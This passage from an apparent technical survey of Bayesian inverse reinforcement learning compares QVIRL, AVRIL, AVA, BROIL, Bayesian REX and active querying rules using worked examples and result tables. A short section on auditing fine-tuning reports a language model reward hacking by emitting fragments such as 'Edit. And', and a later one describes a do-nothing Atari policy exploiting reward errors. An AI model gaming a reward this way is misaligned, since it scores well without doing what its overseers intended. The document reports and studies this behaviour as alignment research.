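−Σ log P(a|s) + KL(q(R) ‖ p(R))

Each P(a|s) is the averaged probability, and the second term compares the implied distribution of rewards with the prior. In finite problems, the comparison covers all states and actions, including those the expert never visited. In continuous problems, it covers a sample of recorded steps and any available steps from other sources, such as the learner's own attempts. The user then has to choose how much weight to give the comparison, so QVIRL needs more tuning than the contrast with AVRIL's λ might suggest.

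### Log of an average, average of a log

The standard variational objective averages the log-likelihood over q. QVIRL's loss instead averages the likelihood of each decision over q before taking the logarithm, and this difference matters for long records.

Suppose an expert faces the same choice between two actions 1,000 times and picks the first 800 times. The prior on the difference in value has mean 0 and variance 2, and β = 1. The correct posterior is centred near 1.39 with a standard deviation of about 0.08. But a broad distribution can also predict the first action 80% of the time on average, and QVIRL's data term scores it just as well. The prior term then determines which distribution is chosen, and the loss is lowest at a mean of about 1.63 and a standard deviation of about 1.12. That is not far below the prior's standard deviation of 1.41, and more data of the same kind would hardly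 reduce it. QVIRL can therefore be far too unsure when the expert faces the same choice many times, which is the opposite of AVRIL's fault.

### A hundred random grids

Bajgar and colleagues tested calibration on 100 random 8 × 8 grids. Each cell had its own random reward, and a tenth of all moves went in a random direction. The observer saw five demonstrations of at most five steps each, knew the transition probabilities, and used the same β as the simulated expert. As the reference for the true posterior, they used 5,000 ValueWalk samples per grid. They gave AVRIL an advantage by choosing the λ that worked best on ten other grids.

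| | ValueWalk | QVIRL | AVRIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward inside the 90% interval | 89% | 90% | 52% |
| Expert's action probability inside the 90% interval | 91% | 91% | 73% |
| Log density of the true reward | −2.43 | −2.44 | −7.57 |
| Distance from ValueWalk's distribution of rewards | 0 | 0.49 | 1.70 |
| Distance from ValueWalk's predicted policy | 0 | 0.21 | 0.25 |

AVRIL's 90% intervals miss the true reward almost half the time, as expected, since the method ignores most of the uncertainty. QVIRL's intervals contain the true reward about as often as they should, and QVIRL is close to exact sampling by most of these measures. The surprising exception is its predicted policies, which are only slightly closer to ValueWalk's than AVRIL's are.

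Good coverage is easy in this test, however. The true rewards came from the same distribution that the observer used as a prior, so an observer who ignored the expert and reported the prior would also have been right about 90% of the time. If the stated spread of 3 is a standard deviation, the prior's log density would have been about −2.52, barely worse than ValueWalk's −2.43. With at most 25 decisions for 64 cells, there was little to learn about most rewards. The test shows that QVIRL doesn't become overconfident as AVRIL does. Testing whether it becomes more certain at the right rate would require longer records, where its loss is most likely to cause trouble.

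### A lander, a highway and two Atari games

On larger problems there is no exact posterior to compare with, so Bajgar and colleagues measured how well the learner performed the task and how well it predicted the expert's held-out actions. In Lunar Lander, the learner lands a spacecraft between two flags by firing its engines, given eight measurements such as position and tilt. In Highway, it changes lane or speed in traffic. QVIRL reached the expert's level with fewer demonstrations than AVRIL, IQ-Learn or behavioural cloning, and its results varied less between runs. The other methods caught up by 15 demonstrations in Lunar Lander and 3 in Highway. After a single demonstration, QVIRL was much better at predicting the expert's actions, while the others had overfitted.

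For the Atari games Pong and Space Invaders, QVIRL received only the screen pixels and 20 recorded games. Bajgar and colleagues describe it as the first Bayesian IRL method trained from raw pixels.

| | Pong, score | Pong, log-likelihood | Space Invaders, score | Space Invaders, log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 19.1 | −14.8 | 597 | −18.7 |
| IQ-Learn | 20.0 | −12.4 | 740 | −9.0 |
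| AVRIL | −5.2 | −8.8 | 658 | −18.6 |
| QVIRL | 19.7 | −2.1 | 701 | −5.2 |

IQ-Learn, which has no posterior, plays as well as QVIRL or slightly better. The differences of 0.3 points and 39 points are within the standard errors, so modelling uncertainty had no clear effect on the score here.

QVIRL predicts held-out expert actions much better than IQ-Learn, but its predictions are still poor. Both games have six actions in their standard versions, so a uniform guess would score −1.8 per action, better than any method in the table. The other methods are penalised heavily because they often give almost no probability to an action that the expert then takes. QVIRL makes this mistake less often because averaging over uncertain Q-values makes its predictions less extreme. Dividing IQ-Learn's Q-values by a well-chosen constant would also make its predictions less extreme, and without that comparison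 it is hard to tell how much of the gap is due to a better posterior.

QVIRL's distribution over Q* can also be used to choose cautious policies and to decide which demonstrations to ask for. AVRIL has no such distribution, so it supports neither use directly.

### Language models, token by token

Text generation fits the same framework. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or part of one), and the next state is the text with that token added. Since the transition is certain, the Bellman equation requires only the single next state in the record.

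Cai, Yuan and colleagues (2024) apply AVRIL's objective to language model alignment in *Approximated Variational Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Alignment*. Their method, Approximated Variational Alignment (AVA), adds a component to the language model that outputs a mean and standard deviation for the reward after each token. AVA uses the model's scores for possible next tokens as Q-values. The method can learn from good example texts alone or from pairs of responses in which people preferred one to the other. The version for pairs adds terms that make the rejected response less likely and its final reward lower. Standard reward models give each whole response a single reward and use the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability of preferring one response to another is a logistic function of the difference between their rewards.

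Cai and colleagues measured how often the reward was higher for the response that people had preferred.

| Data and starting model | Bradley-Terry | AVA from preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness, GPT-2 | 70.0% | 70.3% |
| Harmlessness, BART | 69.0% | 72.3% |
| Helpfulness, GPT-2 | 69.4% | 72.4% |
| Helpfulness, BART | 67.6% | 74.8% |
| Summaries, GPT-2 | 59.3% | 61.8% |
| Summaries, BART | 59.3% | 64.3% |

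Removing the Bellman constraint and the prior lowered accuracy in all six cases, so the structure borrowed from AVRIL helps. The gains were smaller when AVA was used to train a 7-billion-parameter model directly. AVA won 13.7% of harmlessness comparisons against Direct Preference Optimization, a common non-Bayesian method, and lost 12.5%; the rest were ties. On summaries, it won 44.9% and lost 44.1%.

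None of these results depends on the uncertainty estimate. Cai and colleagues use only the mean of the learned reward to train a language model, and they don't test whether the standard deviations are accurate. The standard deviations are presumably no more trustworthy than AVRIL's, since AVA takes its objective from AVRIL. AVA's results are better evidence that a Bellman constraint is a good regulariser than that the method can measure uncertainty about a language model's reward.

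### Auditing what fine-tuning rewarded

In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) try to infer what objective a language model acquired in training, and they make the uncertainty about it their main output. Their evidence is pairs of completions of the same prompt, one from the original model and one from a version fine-tuned to be less toxic. They treat a whole completion as a single action, so there are no later steps to plan for and Q equals the reward. The reward is a weighted sum of features from the model's internal representation of the text. They combine a Gaussian prior on the weights with the Bradley-Terry likelihood, and approximate the posterior with an independent Gaussian for each weight.

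The likelihood suits this evidence well because the fine-tuning maximised a reward R minus a penalty, with weight c, for departing from the original model. A model that has fully optimised this objective gives each completion its original probability times exp(R/c), up to a constant. Given one completion from each model, the probability that a particular one came from the tuned model is then exactly a logistic function of the difference in reward divided by c. The original model's probabilities cancel out, along with any preferences they reflect, so the method infers only what the fine-tuning added.

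The fine-tuning had used a toxicity classifier as its reward, so Bou and colleagues could check the inferred reward against it. The inferred reward was higher for the tuned model's completion in 75% of pairs with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, and in 77% with an 8-billion-parameter one. The predicted probabilities were off by about four percentage points on average.

They also fed in the evidence in five rounds, using each posterior as the next prior, and then fine-tuned the original model on the mean inferred reward. Fine-tuning on the reward from the first round led to reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. The model avoided toxic words by producing fragments such as "Edit. And". With rewards from later rounds, it wrote coherent text and became about as non-toxic as a model trained on the real classifier. Accuracy, the usual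 test for a reward model, was about the same after one round as after five, so it would not have revealed this difference.

Bou and colleagues attribute the improvement to a narrower posterior. They measure its width by the logarithm of the determinant of the covariance matrix, which falls from −196 with a single round to −897 with five. This Llama model represents text with 2,048 numbers, each with its own weight, so the fall amounts to an average reduction of about 16% in the standard deviation. Most of the uncertainty about individual weights remains. Exact Bayesian updating would give the same posterior whether the same evidence came in one batch or five, so the difference between one round and five must come from the amount of evidence used or from the approximation.

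The posterior was more useful for flagging unusual text. When the researchers inserted irrelevant keywords into prompts, the variance of the reward distinguished the affected completions from clean ones with a score of 0.86 to 0.88, where 0.5 is chance. The toxicity classifier scored below 0.6. They also report a correlation of 0.989 between this variance and a text's distance from the training data. Much of this correlation is built into the model, because the variance of a weighted sum grows with the size of the features regardless of the evidence. The variance therefore won't flag a text with ordinary features, even if the weighted sum can't express the objective.

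## From the posterior to a policy that imitates the expert

A posterior can help an observer predict what the expert will do next, including mistakes, or help an apprentice do what the expert values. These aims require different policies. In the earlier example, the expert picked right rather than left eight times out of ten. The posterior for p, the probability of picking right, is Beta(9, 3) with a mean of 0.75, so the observer should expect the expert to pick right three times in four.

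The apprentice needs to know which state is better, and right is better whenever p is above ½. The density of p is 495p⁸(1 − p)². Integrating it from 0 to ½ gives the probability that left is better:

495 × [1/(9 × 2⁹) − 2/(10 × 2¹⁰) + 1/(11 × 2¹¹)] = 67/2048 ≈ 0.033

Right is therefore the better state with probability 0.967, and the apprentice should pick it every time. Picking left a quarter of the time, as the expert probably does, would lower the value by an average of 0.26 per decision, a quarter of the expected 1.03 difference in value. This holds even if the expert had good private reasons for going left, because an apprentice who goes left at random won't reliably do so when those reasons apply. So adding fresh noise, as Singh and colleagues did, makes sense for predicting Tetris moves but not for acting.

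### Planning for the average reward

After the garage loses most of its mechanics, the easygoing bus manager would keep a worn bus on the road and the cautious one would still send it in. Suppose an apprentice takes over the buses, and the posterior gives the easygoing manager a probability of 60%. A worn bus then has these values:

| Policy for worn buses | Easygoing (60%) | Cautious (40%) | Average |
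|---|---|---|---|
| Keep running them | 6 | −6 | 1.2 |
| Send them in | 4.9 | −1.3 | 2.4 |

Running the bus is probably what the manager would want, but sending it in is better on average because it does less harm if the apprentice has guessed wrong.

Ramachandran and Amir find the policy with the best average by replacing each reward with its posterior mean and solving the resulting MDP. Here the mean reward for a worn engine is 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × (−3) = 0.6, and planning with rewards of 13, 0.6 and 0 gives the same values of 1.2 and 2.4.

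The proof uses the same linear formula as PolicyWalk, V^π = (I − γP)⁻¹R for a fixed policy π. The value of state s is therefore w · R, where w is one row of the inverse matrix and doesn't depend on R. Taking the expectation over the posterior gives

E[V^π(s)] = E[w · R] = w · E[R]

so the expected value of a policy equals its value under the mean reward. Every finite MDP has a policy that is optimal in all states at once. The optimal policy for the mean reward therefore maximises expected value from every starting state. The argument assumes that the apprentice learns nothing more about the reward while acting.

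### Does the theorem hold for every norm?

Ramachandran and Amir make a stronger claim in their Theorem 3. They define the policy loss as ‖V*(R) − V^π(R)‖ₚ, the p-norm of the losses in all states, and say that the same policy minimises the expected loss for every p. For p = 1 this follows from the proof. No policy can have a higher value than V*, so the losses are never negative and the norm is their sum. The expected sum is smallest when the expected value is highest in every state.

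The claim is false for other norms. Suppose two reward functions, R₁ and R₂, are equally probable, and the apprentice must choose between actions x and y in each of two unrelated states. In state 1, x loses 1 if R₁ is true, and y loses 1.1 if R₂ is true. In state 2, x loses 1.1 if R₁ is true, and y loses 1 if R₂ is true. Planning for the mean reward selects x in state 1 and y in state 2.

| Policy | Losses under R₁ | Losses under R₂ | Expected loss, p = 1 | p = 2 | p = ∞ |
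|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x in state 1, y in state 2 | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x in both | 1 and 1.1 | 0 and 0 | 1.05 | 0.74 | 0.55 |

When p is greater than 1, the norm of two losses is less than their sum, so it favours policies whose losses all occur under the same reward function. The mistake does little practical harm because Ramachandran and Amir used p = 1 in their experiments, and that norm is proportional to the average loss over starting states, which is usually what matters.

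### The mean or the most probable reward?

Choi and Kim object that planning for the mean reward can produce a policy inconsistent with the demonstrations, because the posterior mean averages over all reward functions, including many under which the expert's actions would be mistakes. They recommend planning for the most probable reward function instead.

Their example is a chain of five states with γ = 0.9. One action moves right with probability 0.6 and left with probability 0.4, and the other always returns to the left end. The true rewards are 0.1 at the left end, 1 at the right end and 0 in between, so the expert always tries to move right. The observer sees the optimal action for every state and has to infer only the two end rewards. Yet the policy that is optimal for the posterior mean takes the returning action in the leftmost state, and with a uniform prior it does so in the two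 leftmost states. In both cases, the most probable reward gives the expert's policy.

The first of these results is partly due to the prior. Choi and Kim centre a normal prior with variance 1 on each true reward and describe this as setting the prior mean to the truth. But they also restrict the rewards to between 0 and 1, which moves the prior means to about 0.47 and 0.54. Only the peak of the prior stays at the true rewards, and this favours the most probable reward. If an agent that walks into the end of the chain stays where it is, always trying to move right is optimal only when the right end's reward is at least 3.9 times the left end's. The ratio of the prior means is far lower. The uniform prior has no peak, so the result with that prior is better evidence for the objection.

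A defender of the mean can reply that the rewards that make a given policy optimal are defined by linear inequalities. They form a convex set, so the average of any rewards in the set is also in it. The mean can therefore contradict the demonstrations only if the posterior gives some probability to rewards under which the expert made a mistake. An observer who believes the expert may have made a mistake should sometimes depart from the demonstrations. Otherwise, the observer should use a larger β.

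A defender of Choi and Kim's approach can reply that observers often choose β and the prior for convenience, so staying close to what the expert did gives some protection against a bad choice. But planning for the most probable reward ignores how much probability other rewards have. In the bus example, the most probable reward is the easygoing manager's, and planning for it earns 1.2 instead of 2.4. The most probable reward also depends on how one describes the problem, because the peak of a density over rewards generally doesn't correspond to the peak of the same distribution over Q-values. The map between the two stretches some regions more than others.

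Ramachandran and Amir prefer the mean because the posterior typically has several peaks, and the mean represents it better than any single peak does. The mean is debatable as a description of the expert, since neither manager has a reward of 0.6 for a worn engine, but it is still the right number to use for planning.

Choi and Kim also compared the two estimates on grids, using the same prior and likelihood for both. The table shows how much value the resulting policies lost under the true reward.

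| Grid and number of unknown rewards | Gaussian prior: mean | Gaussian prior: most probable | Uniform prior: mean | Uniform prior: most probable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 × 24, 36 rewards | 2.21 | 0.16 | 1.38 | 0.13 |
| 24 × 24, 144 rewards | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| 32 × 32, 64 rewards | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.35 | 1.63 |
| 32 × 32, 256 rewards | 0.90 | 0.77 | 2.24 | 1.34 |

The most probable reward did better than the mean reward in seven of the eight comparisons. But the Gaussian prior was the distribution that generated the rewards, and when the prior and likelihood are correct, no policy can beat the mean-reward policy on average. Either the sampler had not converged, the expert differed from the assumed one, or the results reflect chance, since each is an average over only ten sets of demonstrations. On a simulated racetrack, the most probable reward also gave a better imitation of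 a fast driver. The driver reached the goal in 20 steps, while the apprentice took 25 with the most probable reward and 33 with the mean. These results are a good practical reason to use the most probable reward when the alternative is a mean from an unreliable sampler, but they don't refute the theorem that the mean-reward policy is optimal on average.

### Why averaging values is a different rule

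An observer who has inferred V directly can average the sampled value functions and pick the action whose next state has the highest average value. Sell and Singh did this to control their mountain car. The method needs no planning, but it doesn't maximise expected value.

Suppose a robot fetches a drink for someone who is equally likely to prefer tea or coffee. The favourite drink is worth 10 and the other 0. The robot can fetch water from the hall, which is worth 6 either way, or go to the kitchen and choose between tea and coffee there. Without discounting, the kitchen has an optimal value of 10 for both a tea drinker and a coffee drinker, because the best plan from there is to take the favourite drink. The average V of the kitchen is therefore 10, and a robot that acts greedily on average values goes there. But it doesn't know which drink to take, so it gets 5 on average, less than the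 6 it would have got from water.

Each sampled V assumes optimal play for its own reward function. Averaging them gives the value the robot could expect if someone revealed the true reward as soon as it arrived. In general,

E[V*(s, R)] ≥ V*(s, E[R])

which follows from Choi and Kim's proof that V* is a convex function of the rewards. The two sides are equal if a single policy is optimal from s under every plausible reward, and then averaging values does no harm.

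The averaged values are 10 for the kitchen and 5 for each drink, so the inverse Bellman map gives the kitchen a reward of 10 − 5 = 5, although its reward is 0 for both tea drinkers and coffee drinkers. Converting each sampled V to a reward function, averaging the reward functions and then planning once avoids this error.

Average values are more useful for predicting the expert, who does know the reward. A tea drinker and a coffee drinker would both go to the kitchen, as the rule predicts.

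### Bounding the loss

Planning for the mean reward gives the apprentice a policy, but no estimate of how much worse that policy might be than the optimal one. Brown and Niekum estimate this loss from posterior samples in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017). For each sampled reward function, they compute the difference in value between the optimal policy and the apprentice's policy. They then take a high percentile of these losses, which is called the value at risk in finance. Since doubling all rewards would double the loss, they require the absolute values of the reward weights to sum to 1.

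A finite sample only gives an estimate of the percentile, so the bound uses a loss slightly further up the sorted list. With 1,000 samples, the 950th smallest loss estimates the 95th percentile, and the 961st is an upper bound on it with 95% confidence. This calculation assumes the samples are independent, so correlated samples from a random walk give less than 95% confidence.

Brown and Niekum tested the bound on 200 random 9 × 9 grids with γ = 0.9. The bound on the 95th percentile averaged 0.94 after a single perfect demonstration and 0.13 after nine. The bound exceeded the true loss in 98% of cases. A guarantee that Syed and Schapire published in 2008 gave bounds of 143 and 48 for the same numbers of demonstrations. Those bounds are uninformative, because rewards in these grids lie between −1 and 1 and so the loss can't exceed 20. The older guarantee would have needed 23,146 demonstrations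 to give a bound of 0.94.

The comparison makes the Bayesian bound look better than it should, because that bound depends on a prior and an estimate of how reliable the expert is, while the older guarantee needs neither. When the simulated expert took a random action 20% of the time and Brown and Niekum set β to 50, the bound was often lower than the true loss. Values of β above 1 and up to 10 gave highly accurate bounds.

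They also ranked three driving policies after one demonstration of safe driving, in which the driver changed lanes at random but never hit another car.

| Policy | Collisions | Bayesian bound on loss | Worst-case bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids cars, prefers the right lane | 0 | 0.85 | 5.51 |
| Ignores other cars | 13.65 | 1.09 | 1.93 |
| Tries to hit other cars | 42.75 | 2.44 | 4.11 |

The worst-case bound is calculated with the reward function that penalises the largest difference between how often the demonstrator and the policy encounter each feature. The safe policy spends much more time in the right lane than the demonstrator did, so this bound ranks it last. The Bayesian bound gives little weight to that reward function, because the demonstrator changed lanes at random, which a driver with a strong lane preference wouldn't do.

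### Trading average return for safety

The value at risk can also guide the choice of policy. Brown and Niekum started from a policy learned from one demonstration and changed one action at a time whenever this lowered the 99th percentile of the loss. The resulting policy avoided a type of terrain that the demonstrator had also avoided, though that terrain might be only slightly bad. This search doesn't scale well, since finding the policy with the best value at risk is NP-hard. Value at risk also doesn't reflect how bad the outcomes beyond the percentile are.

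Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, therefore use the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average return over a stated worst fraction of the posterior. Their method, BROIL, chooses the policy that maximises

λ × (average return) + (1 − λ) × CVaR

With λ = 1, this is the mean-reward policy. With λ = 0, only the worst cases count.

Suppose the probability that the bus manager is cautious is now 10%, and CVaR is the average over the worst tenth of cases. Running a worn bus has an average value of 4.8 and a CVaR of −6. Sending it in has an average value of 4.3 and a CVaR of −1.3. Sending it in therefore lowers the average by 0.5 but raises the CVaR by 4.7, and BROIL selects it for any λ below about 0.9.

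To find the best policy, BROIL uses the expected discounted number of times that a policy takes each action in each state. The return under any reward function is linear in these numbers. For a worst fraction q, the CVaR of a return X is

max over z of z − E[max(0, z − X)]/q

and the best z is the quantile where the worst fraction begins. The whole problem then becomes a linear program, which BROIL can solve for thousands of states in a few hundred seconds on a laptop.

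In one test, a factory can replace a machine's parts at a known typical cost or do nothing, which usually costs little but is occasionally very expensive as the machine ages. The mean-reward policy never replaces anything. With λ = 0, the policy always replaces parts in the oldest state and sometimes replaces them in the two middle states. Randomizing between the two actions can be better than any fixed rule here because it spreads the risk over several uncertain costs.

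Brown and colleagues also offer a version that measures return relative to the expert's. This avoids a serious problem with CVaR, which depends on the overall level of the rewards even though an expert's choices may not reveal it. Suppose the posterior gives 80% to the easygoing manager, 10% to the cautious one and 10% to a gloomy one, whose rewards are the easygoing manager's minus 10. The gloomy manager makes the same choices as the easygoing one, but all the gloomy manager's values are 20 lower. A worn bus is worth −14 to the gloomy manager if it runs and −15.1 if it goes in. The gloomy manager now makes up the whole worst tenth, so a policy with λ = 0 runs the bus and ignores the risk of serving a cautious manager.

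Subtracting the return of the expert's old policy, which sends in worn buses, removes the constant. Running the bus then gains 1.1 for the easygoing and gloomy managers and loses 4.7 for the cautious one, so the apprentice sends it in. Brown and colleagues saw a similar difference on a grid where a demonstrator had avoided red cells. With λ = 0, the relative version avoided all red cells, while the absolute version took a shortcut through one, partly because the ordinary white cells also carried a penalty in the worst cases.

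### Rewards from ranked demonstrations

BROIL needs a posterior, and for video games the usual likelihood is too slow to compute. Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, replace it with a likelihood for ranked demonstrations. Their method, Bayesian REX, applies the Bradley-Terry model to whole trajectories. If someone ranks trajectory j above trajectory i, the likelihood of this ranking is

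exp(βR(j)) / [exp(βR(i)) + exp(βR(j))]

where R(i) is the total reward along trajectory i. The formula contains no Q*, so it requires no planning.

Bayesian REX first trains a network to describe each game screen by 64 features, then treats the reward as a weighted sum of them. It stores the total of each feature along each trajectory, so testing new weights takes only a few multiplications. With 12 ranked demonstrations, which form 66 pairs, a laptop can draw 100,000 samples of the weights in about five minutes. Ordinary Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning would take more than ten hours of training for one sample.

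The rankings also allow the apprentice to do better than its demonstrators, because they indicate which differences between good and bad play matter. On small grids, Bayesian REX did better than ordinary Bayesian inference when the demonstrations were poor but ranked. With more than five optimal demonstrations and no rankings, the ordinary method was clearly better. On Atari games, where the learner never saw the score, Bayesian REX gave these averages over 30 games:

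| Game | Best demonstration | Mean reward | Most probable reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 5,505 | 5,870 |
| Breakout | 32 | 391 | 393 |
| Enduro | 84 | 488 | 135 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 735 | 606 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,119 | 961 |

Here the mean reward does at least as well as the most probable one. It leads in Enduro and Seaquest by more than the variation between games, and its deficits in Beam Rider and Breakout are within that variation.

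The posterior can also reveal a policy that exploits errors in the inferred reward. In Beam Rider, a policy that did nothing had a predicted average return of 102.5, compared with 57.6 for the best of four partly trained policies, but it actually scored zero. It survived for almost 100,000 steps, so even a slightly positive inferred reward per step added up to a high predicted return. An apprentice that compared only averages would have preferred this policy, but the fifth percentile of its predicted return was −1,557, compared with 31.5 for the trained policy.

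The same check ranked two Breakout policies in the wrong order. A policy trained on the most probable reward scored 401 but had a fifth percentile of −370, while a policy that never released the ball had a fifth percentile of 1. The best demonstration had scored only 32, so the learner had no evidence about what happens when a player breaks through the upper layers of bricks. After Brown and colleagues added one ranked game from each policy, the percentiles changed to 289 and −13.5, respectively. A low fifth percentile can therefore mean that a policy is harmful or merely unlike anything in the demonstrations.

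### Caution in continuous problems

*Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Javed, Brown and colleagues, 2021) extends BROIL to continuous states and unknown transition probabilities. The algorithm, PG-BROIL, repeatedly runs the current policy, computes its return under every sampled reward function, and adjusts the policy, giving extra weight to the reward functions under which it does worst. Because it reuses each run for all the reward functions, it needs no more experience than ordinary reinforcement learning.

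In one test, a robot had to collect rubbish in a white area without straying into the grey border. It learned the reward from only three ranked pairs of demonstrations. A policy trained with PG-BROIL collected 8.4 pieces on average, compared with 1.6 for one trained on the posterior mean, and almost never entered the border. The mean reward function gave about as much reward for staying in the white area as for picking up rubbish, so the robot had little reason to collect any. Many of the sampled reward functions penalised the white area, so the robot could do well under them only by collecting rubbish.

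In the Atari game Boxing, PG-BROIL scored 23.9, while none of the five other methods averaged more than 1.7. Javed and colleagues report results for the best λ in both tests, which favours their method, but the differences are large. Such large differences suggest that the posterior mean is a poor guide when a few rankings leave several quite different rewards plausible. But too much caution can make the policy worse. In a navigation task, training with λ = 0 was unstable and produced a policy with a lower average return and a lower CVaR than λ = 0.2.

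### The price of caution on random grids

Bajgar and colleagues measured how much caution reduces performance when a good approximation of the true posterior is available. They used the 100 random 8 × 8 grids on which they had tested QVIRL's calibration. For each method, they computed one policy for the posterior mean and another that maximised CVaR over the worst 10% of that method's posterior. They evaluated all the policies under the true reward and under ValueWalk's posterior. On their scale, a random policy scores 0 under the true reward and the optimal policy scores 100.

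| Policy | True reward | Posterior average | Worst 10% of posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk, mean | 75.4 | 112.1 | 59.9 |
| ValueWalk, CVaR | 75.8 | 107.7 | 62.1 |
| QVIRL, mean | 70.8 | 106.4 | 49.0 |
| QVIRL, CVaR | 66.9 | 89.6 | 49.7 |
| AVRIL, mean | −22.2 | 5.4 | −86.3 |
| AVRIL, CVaR | 36.7 | 27.1 | 14.0 |
| Truly optimal | 100 | 64.0 | −4.1 |

(Scores above 100 are possible because the true reward sets the scale, and some reward functions in the posterior offer more than the true one.)

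With ValueWalk's samples, caution lowers the average return by 4.4 points and raises the worst tenth by 2.2, with no clear effect under the true reward. With QVIRL, it lowers the average by 16.8 points and raises the worst tenth by only 0.7, well within the standard errors. Bajgar and colleagues conclude that QVIRL approximates the tail of the posterior less well than its mean, and a policy that maximises CVaR relies entirely on the tail. They also write that caution lowers the mean return for all methods, but AVRIL's cautious policy does better than its mean-reward policy in every column, probably because the mean-reward policy is worse than random.

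The policy that is optimal under the true reward scores 64 on the posterior average and −4.1 in the worst tenth, well below ValueWalk's and QVIRL's policies on both measures. The five demonstrations covered at most 25 of the 64 cells, so many of the others could have negative rewards under the posterior. The optimal policy heads for cells with good rewards even if the expert never went near them. This looks reckless to a learner that can't tell from the demonstrations whether those unfamiliar cells have good or terrible rewards.

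## Using uncertainty to decide when to ask the expert

A learner that can't tell whether an unfamiliar cell is good or terrible can avoid it or ask the expert about it. In active inverse reinforcement learning, the learner picks a state, the expert shows what to do there, and the learner updates its posterior before picking the next state. An expert's time is scarce, so the learner needs a rule for choosing which states to ask about.

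### What an answer is worth

In the bus example, the garage has lost its mechanics, and the apprentice's posterior gives the easygoing manager a probability of 60% and the cautious one 40%, with β = 1. The apprentice can ask what the manager would do with a bus in any of the three states.

| State of the bus | Easygoing manager sends it in | Cautious manager sends it in | Entropy of the answer, bits | Expected information, bits |
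|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good engine | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.03 |
| Worn engine | 0.26 | 0.91 | 0.999 | 0.34 |
| In the garage | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 | 0 |

Entropy, H = −Σ p log p, measures how unpredictable an answer is. With two possible answers it runs from 0 bits, when the answer is certain, to 1 bit, when both are equally likely. The expected information gain about the reward is

I(a; R | s) = H(E[P(a|s, R)]) − E[H(P(a|s, R))]

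where both expectations are over the posterior. The first term is the entropy of the answer as the learner predicts it. The second is the entropy that would remain if the learner already knew R, because the expert's choices are partly random. A worn bus is clearly the one to ask about.

The garage example shows why the second term is necessary. Both actions have the same effect on a bus that is already there, so either manager would pick one at random. The answer is as unpredictable as possible but reveals nothing. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025) shows that a rule published by Kweon and colleagues in 2023 fails in such cases because it adds up only the first term along a predicted trajectory. In a grid with a jail cell that nobody can leave, the rule chose the jail every time and the learner learned nothing.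 With the full formula, which the paper calls Reward-EIG, the learner found an optimal policy within 10 queries in all 16 runs.

The first rule for active inverse reinforcement learning avoided the problem in a different way. Lopes, Melo and Montesano (2009), in *Active Learning for Reward Estimation in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compute the expert's probability of each action under every sampled reward function. They divide the range from 0 to 1 into K equal intervals and count the share μₛₐ(k) of samples that put the probability of action a in interval k. The learner asks about the state with the highest average entropy:

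H̄(s) = −(1/|A|) Σₐ Σₖ μₛₐ(k) log μₛₐ(k)

where |A| is the number of actions. With ten intervals, the worn bus scores 0.97 bits and the other two states score 0, because the two managers' probabilities fall in the same interval. Lopes and colleagues chose to measure uncertainty about the policy because uncertainty about the reward need not matter in a given state. If only one action is available there, the expert's answer is certain however little the learner knows about the reward.

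### Two questions for the manager

Learning the reward and choosing good actions can require different questions. Suppose the apprentice can ask about a cracked windscreen or about tyres, and that neither decision affects anything later. Replacing the windscreen is better than leaving it, by either 1 or 4 in reward, with equal probability. One of two tyre brands is better by 0.5, but the apprentice has no idea which.

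| | Windscreen | Tyres |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the manager replaces it, or picks the first brand | 0.73 or 0.98 | 0.62 or 0.38 |
| Policy entropy, bits | 1 | 1 |
| Expected information about the reward, bits | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Expected loss before asking | 0 | 0.25 |
| Expected loss after one answer | 0 | 0.19 |

An observer who wants to know what the manager values should ask about the windscreen, but an apprentice who only has to look after the bus should ask about the tyres, because the apprentice will replace the windscreen whatever the manager says. The rule of Lopes and colleagues gives the two questions the same score because, for each, the manager's choice probability has two equally likely values in different intervals.

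Brown, Cui and Niekum (2019), in *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose questions by the loss that the apprentice risks. Their rule, ActiveVaR, plans a policy π for the most probable reward function and then finds the state that maximises

VaR_α[V*(s, R) − V^π(s, R)]

This is the value at risk that Brown and Niekum had used to bound a policy's loss, now computed separately for each starting state. With α = 0.95, it is 0 for the windscreen and 0.5 for the tyres. The learner stops asking when the highest value at risk falls below a chosen threshold.

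On 8 × 8 grids, ActiveVaR reduced the apprentice's loss faster than either random questions or the entropy rule of Lopes and colleagues. In one example that shows why, the expert had to cross a blue cell from every state on the right-hand side of the grid. The entropy rule's first two questions were next to blue cells, while ActiveVaR's second question gave information about a yellow cell that the apprentice could avoid. In another test, random questions needed 3.45 times as many demonstrations as ActiveVaR to bring the worst loss below 0.01.

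ActiveVaR can still ask about the wrong state, because the loss measured from one state may come from a mistake made in a later one. Bajgar and colleagues describe a task with two decisions in a row. The first gives a reward of +2 or −2 and the second +10 or −10, and the learner doesn't know which action is better in either. A wrong choice therefore loses 4 at the first decision and 20 at the second. With γ = 0.9, the largest possible loss is 4 + 0.9 × 20 = 22 from the first state and 20 from the second, so ActiveVaR asks about the first. If the expert's answers are reliable and the apprentice is equally likely to start in either state, that question lowers the expected loss from 10.5 to 9.5. Asking about the second state would have lowered it to 1.

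### A guarantee for the number of questions

Bajgar and colleagues avoid this problem by using the immediate regret, V*(s) − Q*(s, π(s)), which counts only the loss from the apprentice's next action. They want a policy that is probably approximately correct (PAC), meaning its loss is below ε with posterior probability at least 1 − δ. Since 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), a policy whose immediate regret is always below ε(1 − γ) loses less than ε in total.

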